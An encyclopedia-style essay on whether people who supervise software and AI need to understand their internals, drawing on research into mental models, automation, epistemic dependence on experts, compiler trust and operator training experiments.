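# Whether people should learn how software and AI work inside in order to supervise them

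## What knowing the internals means, and how the dispute arose

Most people who rely on software could not explain how it works, including many whose job is to make sure it works properly. An accounts clerk depends on a payments program, a pilot on a flight computer, and a programmer on an AI system that writes much of the code. The internals are the parts a user does not see: components and their connections, program code, data, and the numbers that an AI model has learned. Computer scientists, psychologists and teachers have argued since at least the 1960s about how much of this ordinary people should know. One side holds that nobody can supervise a machine without some understanding of how it works, and some on that side want everyone to learn to write simple programs. The other side would leave the internals to specialists, auditors and tools, as nearly everybody does with telephones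 and aircraft.

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, described both views as "very strong intuitions". To support the view that users don't need to know the internals, they pointed out that almost anyone can dial overseas, though very few people know how the telephone network functions. For the opposing view, they cited people learning to use word processors from manuals that didn't explain how the systems worked. These people managed to learn, but many of their mistakes seemed to come from not having that explanation.

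The telephone caller, though, only operates the device. When the line goes dead, somebody else finds the fault.

### Operating and supervising

Operating a system means getting it to do what one wants, while supervising it means watching it work, noticing when it goes wrong, finding out why, and stepping in. The supervisor is whoever has that task, whether a licensed plant operator or a person at home with a laptop.

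A junk-mail filter shows the difference. Suppose the owner of a small firm is waiting for an invoice from a new supplier, and the filter has put it in the junk folder. Nothing on the screen signals a mistake, because a hidden message looks the same as one that nobody sent. The owner notices only because she was expecting an invoice. She then has to diagnose the problem. The filter may have misfiled the message, the supplier may have mistyped the address, or a colleague may have set up a rule that moves invoices elsewhere. Finally, she intervenes by retrieving the message, telling the filter to accept the sender, or phoning the supplier.

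She noticed the problem because she knew the business, and she drew on her knowledge of the filter only when she began to diagnose it. If she had assumed that no invoice had been sent because none was in the inbox, she would have shown over-reliance, which is following a system when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The hardest case for any supervisor is an unfamiliar fault that no training covered.

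### Five things a supervisor might know

"Knowing how it works" can mean several things, and a person may have any one of them without the rest.

Procedural knowledge is knowing which steps to take, with or without knowing why they work. The owner opens the junk folder every morning, selects anything that looks genuine and presses "not junk". This deals with every misfiled message, but it doesn't help her when the invoice is in neither the inbox nor the junk folder.

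A device model, a term from Kieras and Bovair, is a person's knowledge of a machine's internal parts and how they connect to its controls and indicators. For the filter, that knowledge might be as follows. The provider's server refuses mail from addresses on a blocklist and passes the rest to a component that scores each message by how much it resembles junk. Messages above a set score go to the junk folder, and the user's own rules then sort the others. An owner who knows this can work out that a message in neither the inbox nor the junk folder was either refused by the server or removed by one of her own rules, so she knows where to look next. She doesn't need to know how the component calculates the score.

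Principles are the general theory behind a system, such as thermodynamics for a power plant or statistics for a junk-mail filter. Any filter that sorts mail by score makes two kinds of error, missing junk and misfiling good mail, and moving the cut-off reduces one but increases the other. If 100 of 1,000 messages are junk, and the filter catches 95% of the junk and misfiles 1% of the good mail, the junk folder will hold 95 junk messages and 9 good ones, so about one in twelve is there by mistake. Knowing this gives a user a sound reason to check the folder, but it doesn't help them find a particular invoice.

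Program code is the written instructions that the computer carries out. Few users see it, but someone who could read the filter's code might find a line that compares each sender with the owner's contact list letter by letter, so that "Accounts@" and "accounts@" count as different people. Statistics would not have revealed this.

A person can also know how developers train an AI model. The scoring component of a modern filter is usually such a model. Its developers collected many messages labelled "junk" or "wanted" and ran a procedure that adjusted the model's numbers until its scores fitted the labels. A person who knows this can ask who did the labelling. If thousands of users press "junk" to get rid of newsletters they signed up for, the model learns to treat newsletters as junk, even though the code contains no error. Much of what educators call AI literacy, the knowledge and skills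 a non-specialist needs to use and judge AI, is of this kind. Definitions of AI literacy differ on whether it includes programming.

### Why reading code is not reading a model

The literacy scholar Vee writes in *Understanding Computer Programming as a Literacy* that to read code, a person has to turn "hyper-explicit directions" into a working model of what the computer is doing. A large program may have millions of lines, more than any one person has read, but people wrote its rules, and a patient programmer can trace a given result back to the lines that produced it.

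A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a different sort of object. The program that runs it is fairly short and consists mostly of instructions to multiply and add long lists of numbers. What comes out depends on those numbers, the model's parameters. A large model has billions of them, and no person chose their values. Developers start from random values and feed in a stretch of text. The model computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the word that did come next, the error is

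*L* = −ln *p*

A probability of 0.1 for the right word gives an error of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 an error of about 0.7. For each parameter *w*, calculus shows which way a small change would lower the error, and the training program makes that change:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small step size. Repeating this update over a huge amount of text produces a model that writes fluent prose. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers turns it into an assistant.

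The trained model contains no line telling it to treat invoices from new suppliers as suspicious. If it does, that tendency is spread across a great many parameters, which also help compute answers on unrelated subjects. Anyone could read a junk filter with three parameters, say +2 for the word "prize", +1.5 for an unknown sender and −4 for a sender in the contact list. With billions of parameters, the makers can print out every number and still not be able to tell from them what the model will do with tomorrow's mail. Interpretability research, which looks for ways to find out what happens inside a model, has recovered some of this information. Replacing the parameter file changes the model's behaviour completely, without any change to the code.

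Coding basics are still of some use to a person who supervises an AI system, because a model never works alone. Suppose the email provider hands the sorting of mail to a language model. Ordinary software fetches each message, sends text to the model and acts on the reply, and a person with modest programming skill could learn a good deal from it:

- which parts of a message reach the model. If the software drops attachments, the model never received the invoice;
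- what happens when the reply is neither "junk" nor "wanted", and whether the software can delete mail or only move it;
- which test messages, with known right answers, the developers run before each update;
- what the logs record. A log with times and version numbers might show that the misfiling began on the day the provider switched to a new model.

That would settle many real cases, but it would not show why the new model classified the invoice as junk or whether it will do the same to the next supplier's. The owner could find out by sending in altered copies of the message and counting the results, an experiment that requires statistics more than programming. Customers of a commercial service usually have no access to its code or logs, so the practical value of coding basics for them is knowing what to ask the provider for.

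### A wrong theory that works

A person's model of a device can also be false and still serve them well enough. The standard example is the home thermostat. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, the anthropologist Kempton (1986) interviewed Michigan residents and found two theories of how it works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off, and the furnace always burns at the same rate. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat flows, like a tap. Engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but correct and the valve theory as wrong. One well-educated man compared the dial to a car's accelerator and would turn it up high to warm the house faster.

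Others shared Bill's view. Of the 12 people Kempton questioned closely, two held the valve theory in full and at least three more held part of it. In a Welsh survey of residents of 38 new houses, 62% said a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full. From these results and a small set of student answers, Kempton made a rough estimate that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, though he had no national data.

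The valve theory correctly predicts that a higher setting burns more fuel, although the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. People who hold the theory therefore see the point of turning the heating down at night. One informant's husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, wrongly concluded that this saved nothing because the furnace would have to heat everything up again by morning. The valve theory's drawbacks are mainly needless fiddling and wasted fuel when somebody forgets to turn the dial back. Automatic records from one New Jersey house showed that the thermostat setting changed at least hourly whenever anyone was awake. Kempton attributed this to a valve theory, but he had not interviewed the household and acknowledged that a quarrel over the temperature might also explain it.

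Later British research also found wrong ideas about heating, as *Case studies of mental models in home heat control* reports. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* found that residents hardly used the controls at all in about a quarter of the 47 care-home flats studied.

Kempton compared how well each theory served people from day to day. He did not cover broken furnaces, which limits what his study can show about supervision. If the dial stands at 20 degrees and the house has reached 27, someone who holds the feedback theory will conclude that something is stuck. Someone who holds the valve theory will think the dial is open too far, and will probably keep turning it down. UC Irvine's course notes *Mental models* make the general point that a model of what a system does is good for everyday use, while a model of its structure is good for breakdowns and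 hard to pick up from use alone.

### The quarrel over learning to code

The public has argued much more about programming than about device models, and for most of its history that argument had little to do with supervision. People have urged the young to learn programming because it would get them jobs or train their minds. Both reasons are independent of the claim that a person must understand a system to catch its mistakes. For example, somebody would still have to check software even if all programming jobs disappeared.

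The dispute is nearly as old as programming languages. Vee recounts that in 1961 the computer scientist Alan Perlis argued that all undergraduates should learn to program, as they learn to write. Peter Elias replied the same year that computers would soon take instructions in language so natural that there would be little to teach anyone but a few specialists.

Seymour Papert of MIT, whose group worked on Logo, a programming language for children, made the best-known case that programming trains the mind. In Logo, a child types FORWARD 100 or RIGHT 90 to steer a "turtle" across the floor or screen, then defines new commands such as SQUARE. In *Computers for Children*, the introduction to his book *Mindstorms*, Papert (1980) wrote that schools were using computers to program children. In his vision, "the child programs the computer" and meets some of the deepest ideas in mathematics on the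 way. He expected this to change how children learned everything else. Psychologists call this kind of effect transfer, which means using something learned in one setting in another. Tests soon cast doubt on whether Logo produced it.

American schools took up "computer literacy" quickly. Snider (1986), in *Computers*, reported for *Education Week* that 26 states had guidelines on the subject by January 1986, up from six two years earlier. Nine of them required schools to offer specific courses, usually with lessons in a programming language. According to Compute! (1985), a home-computing magazine, the oldest camp in computer literacy insisted that people had to be able to program to be computer literate. Snider also reported a backlash. Marc Tucker of the Carnegie Forum on Education and the Economy pointed out that the vast majority of computer users were not programmers, which is an argument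 about jobs. Marvin Cetron, in a book for school administrators, came closer to the question of supervision. He wanted people to be able to make a computer go and do routine maintenance on it, as with a car, but wrote, "We do not have to know how it works."

Programming then faded from most classrooms. In *Should the computer teach the student…*, Luehrmann (2002), who had campaigned for teaching it since 1972, blamed spreadsheets, which did in a minute what pupils had worked hard to program, and the new Advanced Placement examination in computer science, which turned the subject into a course for future professionals.

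The dispute came back as a question of power. In *Program or Be Programmed*, the media theorist Rushkoff (2010) argued that people must learn to make programs as well as use them, or leave control to those who can. In one passage relevant to supervision, he wrote that users of early pocket calculators did not know how the devices worked but knew exactly what they were asking for, such as a sum or a square root, while someone typing a query into a search engine does not know even that much. The difference matters because a person who knows what the answer should look like can catch a bad one without examining the machine's internals.

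Code.org, a non-profit that started in 2013 with support from Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, took the message to schools. Vee notes that its website quoted supporters who called coding a matter of "civil rights" and the "4th literacy". Years later, in Gizmodo's *Douglas Rushkoff Knows He Fucked Up*, Rushkoff complained that his book had become "a 'learn to code' thing", when he had meant it as a case for the liberal arts and for thinking critically about technology. In the business press, Nusca (2018) argued in *Teaching Kids to Code Is Overrated* that AI would soon replace coders "with code that codes", and that the lasting benefit of a coding course was practice in solving problems.

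In February 2024 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the World Government Summit in Dubai that the usual advice to have children learn computer science was almost exactly wrong. Computing's *Don't encourage kids to code, says Nvidia CEO* quotes him as saying that the industry's job was to build technology "such that nobody has to program". People could study biology, education, manufacturing or farming instead, according to theodp's summary, *Nvidia CEO Says Kids Shouldn't Learn To Code*. TechSpot reported that a month later he told an interviewer that programming would not be essential to being a successful person. Huang was talking about careers, and did not address who would check the software that people no longer had to write.

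Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, answered advice of this kind without naming Huang. In his letter *Learn the Language of Software*, he wrote that it would be remembered as "some of the worst career advice ever given". The letter appeared around the time in 2025 when coders began using the phrase "vibe coding" for accepting AI-written code with barely a look. Ng recalled that the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon had predicted in the 1960s that the programming occupation would become extinct, just as keyboards were replacing punched cards and programming was getting easier. Ng argued that each such step had made coding worth learning for more people. He added that someone who knows the language of software can tell an AI tool more precisely what to build. This second reason applies to giving AI tools instructions and has little bearing on checking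 their output.

The supervision argument became prominent once AI was writing substantial amounts of code. In February 2025 Monica McGill, who heads a research institute on computing education, said in Marketplace's *If AI writes code, is coding still crucial for kids to learn?* that people who do not understand how a system works or what it produces cannot say that it is doing what they want. The fullest statement from 2026 is an August essay in the Observer by an engineer who has worked in software for more than 20 years, including on Google Docs. He reports that many working developers now write very little code by hand, which bears out that part of Elias's 1961 forecast, but he argues that understanding is still necessary. Schools still teach long division despite calculators because it shows how numbers behave, he says, and in his experience the engineers who get the most from AI tools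 are those who spent years writing and reviewing code themselves. He worries that AI has taken over the work through which junior engineers used to develop their judgment.

Others see AI as another layer of abstraction in programming. In *AI is programming's next abstraction. What should we teach?*, Lerner (2026), a Python teacher with more than 30 years' experience, places AI after assembly language, C and Python, each of which let programmers forget a layer of detail. He says that in about a year of coding with AI he has not defined any data structures himself, and that he gets more done with fewer bugs. The comparison works only up to a point. Programmers can forget the layer beneath Python because the software that translates it follows fixed rules and rarely makes errors. They have no such assurance that a language model's code will match their request. Lerner also has three decades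 of experience, so his results cannot show how a beginner would fare.

Popular advice still mixes the arguments. An article in the Daily Maverick (2026) tells South African parents that children should learn to code because someone has to assess what AI produces. Its main figure comes from a poll by the bank Investec, whose schools programme the article promotes. Investec asked what a pupil should learn first for a career in technology, and 26% of the 204 respondents chose coding fundamentals, while 65% chose problem-solving.

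The engineer's argument in the *Observer* is about people who supervise AI that writes software. Code is the product there, so an engineer who reads it is checking the work, much as an editor checks a manuscript, without examining the model that produced it. A clerk whose AI system drafts letters or approves payments has no such code to read. To check the work in the same way, she needs to know about letters and payments. Whether knowing something about how the AI works would also help her is a separate question.

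## The arguments for understanding the machine and for leaving inspection to others

The best-known argument that the clerk needs to know more comes from chemical works, power stations and flight decks. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, asked what happens to human operators when a control system takes over the routine running of a plant. She concluded that the operator may matter more as the control system becomes more advanced.

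She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, yet leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. Operators can end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody has thought much about supporting. The operator has to watch the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone who can.

### What happens to the operator's skill

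Taking over is difficult for a person who has only been watching. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring an automatic plant may be a novice again. If the plant then responds oddly, the veteran can't easily tell whether something is broken or the last adjustment was clumsy. By the time the veteran takes over, something has probably already gone wrong, and controlling the plant takes more skill than usual.

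Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall most easily what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge thought operators who were taught theory in a classroom without practical exercises would probably not understand or remember much of it. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The engineer in the *Observer* has the same worry about junior programmers.

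An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must act at once after hours of passive watching doesn't have that preparation.

Bainbridge cited laboratory research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Rare faults therefore need automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. A control system can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a cooling pipe leaks, the controller may open a valve steadily wider to hold the temperature constant, and the display will look normal until the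 valve can open no further.

### The argument in steps

Bainbridge did not set out her reasoning as a formal argument. With two assumptions added that she left unstated, about who else could help and what organisations owe their staff, the case for teaching supervisors how a system works goes like this:

1. Designers automate the work they can specify in advance and leave a person to deal with the rest, including faults that nobody foresaw. (Empirical.)
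2. No written procedure covers a fault that nobody foresaw. (True by definition, though how often such faults occur is an empirical question.)
3. A person who has no procedure to follow responds better if she knows how the system works. (Empirical.)
4. People who only watch a system lose that knowledge or never acquire it. (Empirical.)
5. Nobody who already has the knowledge can step in soon enough. (Empirical, and the answer varies from system to system.)
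6. An organisation that gives someone a responsibility ought to equip her for it. (Moral.)

Organisations that rely on human supervisors should therefore teach them how the system works and give them regular practice in using what they learn.

Most of the dispute is about whether knowing how a system works inside helps people respond to unfamiliar faults. Bainbridge asserted that it does, but her short paper offers little direct evidence. Experiments comparing operators with and without this knowledge are a better test.

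"How the system works" can also refer either to the work being done or to the computer that controls it. When Bainbridge wrote that an operator needs an adequate knowledge of "the process", she meant the chemical or physical process that the computer controls. For a payments clerk, the equivalent is knowing who is owed what and what a normal invoice looks like. Much of her argument therefore supports keeping up knowledge of the work itself. She said less about knowledge of the controlling computer, but she wrote that people need to know which tasks it is handling and how, or they will have the same trouble as human teams that haven't settled who does what. She also wrote that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to reach them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

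Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator, which can be quite primitive if it only has to teach the plant's basic behaviour. No simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, but a trainer can set up rare faults that the trainee does not know about, so that the trainee practises general strategies for finding out what is wrong. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for "intelligence". The most successful automated systems may need the greatest spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to do anything.

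Some of Bainbridge's points support leaving inspection to others. Organisations install a computer because it decides faster and takes more factors into account than a person can. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how it can assess them. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task", and a course on the computer's internals would not change that. Nor would a course extend anyone's attention span beyond half an hour. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

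Her paper still shapes the discussion. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three technology-dependent fields to look for where the ironies persisted. The blog series *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her argument to office work in which AI agents do the job and a person monitors them.

### Knowing things through other people

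The philosophical case for delegation comes from Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), which is about knowledge in general rather than machines. Hardwig started from things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to gather it for all of them.

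Hardwig argued that people can rationally believe an expert's conclusion without having seen the evidence for it. Suppose that an expert, A, has examined a payments program and concluded that it calculates tax correctly. A clerk, B, couldn't carry out the examination or judge its quality, and she might not understand the report. B can still rationally believe that the program is correct, according to Hardwig, if "B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe" it. Her reasons concern A's training and the work A has done, and are not evidence about the program. If such beliefs did not count as rational, Hardwig argued, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because more of their beliefs would rest on evidence they had not seen.

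Hardwig considered whether a responsible person should instead read up on a subject until she can check the expert herself. Anyone can do this for a few subjects, but someone who tried it for everything would end up with crude, poorly tested beliefs that were less rational than the ones she could have borrowed. Asking a second expert about the first would not make her independent either, because she would then be relying on the second. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself, and that even a patient whose doctors disagree should not diagnose himself after reading a little about the problem.

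Specialists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a 99-author physics paper that measured short-lived "charmed" particles. The team had spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how the team reached a given number in the paper. Engineers who work on a large software system are probably in a similar position.

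Hardwig allowed that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering up for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to outsiders than to other experts, who can test the argument itself. He also conceded that when the best experts disagree, the layperson has no rational way to decide and must suspend judgment or choose on some other basis.

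Other philosophers think he conceded too little. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. If this were so for software inspectors, supervisors would gain little by deferring to them. But the evidence concerns judgment under uncertainty, and much of an inspector's work is closer to measurement, such as running a program on a thousand test invoices and counting the errors. Shevchenko (2024), in *On epistemic dependence*, warns that accepting Hardwig's thesis uncritically could create a gap between knowledge and understanding. A supervisor might then know that a system is sound without being able to say what an unsound one would look like.

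When applied to supervision, Hardwig's argument is limited by time. An audit in March gives the clerk good reason to believe that the program calculates tax correctly. It gives her much less reason to think that today's payments are right if the vendor updated the program in June and a new supplier has just sent a file in an odd format. Someone or something has to monitor today's payments, which could be an automatic check or a specialist on call. The argument for delegation can still hold, but it depends on whether competent help can arrive before the damage is done. A telephone customer with a dead line can wait for an engineer, but Bainbridge used an aircraft in flight as her example of a system that someone has to stabilise because it cannot be shut down.

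### Tested results without an explanation

Medicine provides another argument for not studying the internals. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have given patients lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. The evidence of their results justifies using such treatments.

Plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that this was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group,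 and the trial stopped early. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although their developers had reasons to expect them to work.

Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they thoroughly understand the forces and materials involved. Medical knowledge is much patchier, so careful tests of results are a better guide than convincing stories about causes. If a diagnostic AI model that nobody can explain detects more disease than the alternatives in proper trials, a hospital that rejects it for something easier to understand will miss illnesses it could have treated.

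Some authors have called the preference for explainable systems a "lethal prejudice", and *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to that charge. An earlier version of the paper argues that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that designers should take this preference into account. The preference may well affect which systems hospitals adopt, but it does not show that clinicians who understand a system catch more of its mistakes. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* comes closer to showing this, arguing that even an approximate explanation, produced after the model has given its answer, can make clinicians and AI more accurate as a team. If so, tests of results would themselves favour giving people explanations. Blackman, reviewing the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case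 against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

Both camps often cite the same medical example. A neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The records were accurate, but hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk. A doctor who used the score to decide whom to admit might have sent home people who badly needed care. The researchers therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. Defenders of tested black boxes reply that the network correctly predicted who would die under existing treatment, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on. Both points seem right. Seeing the danger required knowing how hospitals treat asthma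 and where the model's data came from, neither of which requires programming.

The comparison with drugs is weaker for software. A tablet bought next year will contain the same compound that was tested in the trial, but a vendor may replace an AI model overnight, and users may start giving the model cases unlike those in the trial. Advocates of testing accept that hospitals should restrict each system to tasks on which it has passed tests and keep auditing it. To stay within those limits, the people using the system need to know what the tests covered and recognise cases they did not cover.

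### Choosing whom to trust

Delegation doesn't remove judgment altogether, because someone still has to choose the expert. Hardwig admitted that a layperson can spot only the more obvious quacks. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up this problem, and objected that Hardwig had paid too little attention to the reasons a novice can have for trusting one expert over another. He listed five sources of evidence. Suppose two consultants disagree about whether a firm's payments program is safe, and the owner cannot judge the technical question. She can consider:

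- the arguments each consultant gives for their own view and against the other's;
- whether other experts agree with one of them;
- what experts who assess other experts think of them, including any formal qualifications;
- signs of interest or bias;
- their past track records.

The owner can learn something from a debate that she only half follows. If one consultant answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman warned that a polished speaker can seem more expert without being so. The consultants' interests are often easier to check than their expertise. Goldman cited figures on new cancer drugs, published by Friedberg and colleagues in 1999, showing that 38% of studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies.

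Agreement among experts is less informative than it seems, and Goldman showed why with some probability. Let *H* be the claim that the program is sound, and suppose consultant X endorses it. The weight of that endorsement is the ratio

P(X endorses *H* | *H* true) / P(X endorses *H* | *H* false)

If X approves 90% of sound programs and 30% of faulty ones, to take made-up figures, the ratio is 3, and an owner who began at even odds should now be 75% confident. When a second consultant, Y, also approves, she multiplies by another ratio:

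P(Y endorses *H* | X endorses *H*, *H* true) / P(Y endorses *H* | X endorses *H*, *H* false)

If Y works independently and is as good as X, the ratio is 3 again, and her confidence rises to 90%. If Y is equally likely to follow X whether X is right or wrong, the ratio is 1, and Y's approval adds nothing, nor would approval from a hundred more consultants like Y.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, if a consultant predicts in June that a program will pay some invoices twice at the end of the year, an owner who cannot read code can check the bank statement in January. Track records reflect only the faults that someone discovers, so a slow theft that an inspector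 overlooks and nobody ever notices will not count against the inspector.

Goldman described his own conclusion as "decidedly mixed", since novices often cannot get the evidence they need. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more sceptical about attempts to solve the problem, but it agrees with Goldman that a novice has little chance of settling the technical question herself, because the experts' training gives them a significant advantage. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes a short coding course will let ordinary users check a specialist's work. A more modest aim would be to teach people what to ask an inspector, including what the inspector examined.

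### Source code and what the machine runs

Even an honest and competent inspector who has read every line of a program may not have examined what the machine runs. Thompson (1984) explained why in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. People write programs as source code, which another program, the compiler, translates into instructions for the machine. If someone has tampered with the compiler, those instructions may contain something that is not in the source, such as a secret way into the system.

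Reading the compiler's source code as well might not reveal tampering, because programmers normally use the existing version of a compiler to translate the next one, and information can pass from version to version without appearing in the source. Thompson gave the harmless example of a character called the vertical tab, which a compiler represents with the number 11. A programmer writes 11 into the compiler's source once and compiles it. The programmer can then replace 11 in the source with the character's name, because the existing compiler supplies the number and builds it into the next version. Thompson showed that tampering can survive in the same way after someone has removed every trace of it from the source.

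He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same thing could happen in other programs that handle programs, and even in the instructions built into hardware, where it would be harder still to detect.

A hidden function that does not appear in the source code is a problem for both sides of the dispute, because neither a supervisor who has learned to read code nor a specialist auditor can find it by reading the source. Testing the program may not help either, since a function that responds only to one rare input would go unnoticed in any test that did not include that input. Thompson suggested that it might be more important to trust the people who wrote the software, which again raises the problem of choosing experts.

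The computer scientist David A. Wheeler worked out a reply in his doctoral dissertation. His method, diverse double-compiling, tests whether a compiler matches its source code by bringing in a second compiler from an unrelated maker:

1. The inspector uses the unrelated compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source. This produces a new compiler. Its machine instructions will differ from the suspect's, but it should do what the source describes.
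2. The inspector uses this new compiler to translate the same source again.
3. The inspector compares the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler, the two files should be identical, because a compiler that does what the source describes produced each file from that source. A mismatch points to tampering or to a harmless difference, such as a date that the compiler writes into its output. A match means that the source accurately describes the suspect compiler, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same tampering.

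Once the test produces a match, reading the source is worthwhile again, but someone still has to read it, and any faults in the source will carry over into the compiled program. The test is a job for specialists and tools, which fits the case for delegation. It requires confidence that the two compilers are not corrupted in the same way, but not complete trust in either.

### An invented example: two checkers with the same blind spot

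The value of a second inspection depends on the same condition. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of 900 faults, or 180. If their misses are independent, the second will miss 20% of the 180 that the first missed, leaving 36 faults, or 4% of the total, that neither finds.

Now suppose that 10% of all faults, 90 of the 900, are invisible to both checkers, perhaps because they trained at the same school or use the same scanning tool. Each checker still misses 180 faults in total, so each misses 90 of the 810 visible ones, or one in nine. If those misses are independent, both checkers miss one in 81 of the visible faults, which is 10. Together with the 90 invisible ones, 100 faults, or about 11%, get past both checkers, nearly three times as many as before.

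A third checker with the same blind spot would reduce the 100 only to about 91. Someone who caught just half of all faults, but whose misses were unrelated to theirs, would reduce it to 50. An ordinary supervisor might be that person. She is a poor inspector by professional standards, but she knows that the firm never orders from a certain supplier in August. The example assumes that her blind spots differ from the specialists', which may not be true if she learned what to look for from the same vendor who trained them.

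### An invented example: how many alarms are real

A supervisor who catches faults will also raise some false alarms. Suppose that an AI system processes 10,000 payments and gets 1% of them wrong. The clerk who supervises it catches 80% of the errors, but she also queries 10% of the payments that are fine. She raises 80 alarms about the 100 faulty payments and 990 about the 9,900 sound ones, so only 80 of her 1,070 alarms, about 7%, are real. In general, if *p* is the share of cases with a fault, *s* the share of faults she catches and *f* the share of sound cases she queries, then

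P(fault | alarm) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If she queried only 2% of the sound payments, she would raise 198 false alarms, and about 29% of all her alarms would be real. If she were instead taught to catch every fault but still queried 10% of the sound payments, that share would rise only from 7% to about 9%. When faults are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the number of false alarms than on the number of faults caught.

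A course that only made her more suspicious could therefore do harm. Her colleagues would have to investigate twelve false alarms for every real one, and might stop taking her queries seriously. Knowledge of the system is useful only if it helps her recognise behaviour that is odd but harmless. Automatic checks have the same problem with false alarms, so replacing her with a tool would not avoid it. Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights confuse an operator.

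### Observations that would count for each side

The case for understanding would gain most from evidence that people who know how a system works handle unfamiliar faults better than people who have spent the same time practising procedures. The training time should be equal because almost any extra training might help. The advantage would also have to last for months with an amount of practice that employers would pay for, without increasing false alarms. Accident reports could add support if they described cases where specialists had missed a fault and the person on duty had time to act but could not interpret the available readings.

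The case for leaving inspection to others would be stronger if evidence showed that knowing how a system works inside makes no difference to how well people handle unfamiliar faults, or that it leads them to overrule systems that are right. It would also be stronger if auditors and tools usually found faults before they did harm, if inspectors using different methods missed different faults, and if qualified help usually arrived in time.

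Many accidents do not support either side. An untrained operator's failure to notice a fault is weak evidence for training if a trained operator would have missed it too. Studies can also attribute success to the wrong kind of knowledge. If two groups of clerks know payments equally thoroughly, and only one has studied how an AI system works, but both catch the same number of its errors, the result supports teaching clerks about payments rather than about how the AI works.

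## Experiments on operators who are taught how equipment works

One way to test Bainbridge's view that operators need to understand the process is to teach some people how a machine works, teach others only which controls to use, and then break the machine. Kieras and Bovair did this with an invented device, so no participant knew anything about it beforehand.

### A control panel and ten procedures

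The device was a small panel connected to a laboratory computer, with a power switch, a three-position selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The aim was to make the last light flash. The 40 people in the experiment learned ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions that the computer simulated. In two of the malfunctions, a different setting would still make the light flash. The other six could not be worked around, so the right response was to type "E" for error and shut the device down.

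Half the people, the rote group, learned only the steps. The other half, the layout group, first studied a diagram and a short text that presented the panel as the controls of a weapon on the *Star Trek* starship. Power ran from the ship to an energy booster and then to two stores, the main and secondary accumulators. The selector determined which store could supply the guns, and that store's button released the power. The booster and the main accumulator each had a light that came on only if the part was working and receiving power. The secondary accumulator had no light. The text did not explain how a booster or an accumulator worked inside.

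Someone who knows how power flows through the equipment can reason about a fault. If the booster's light is on and the main accumulator's is off, power has reached the booster, so the main accumulator must have failed and the secondary one is worth trying. Someone who had learned the procedures by rote could only remember which steps went with that pattern of lights.

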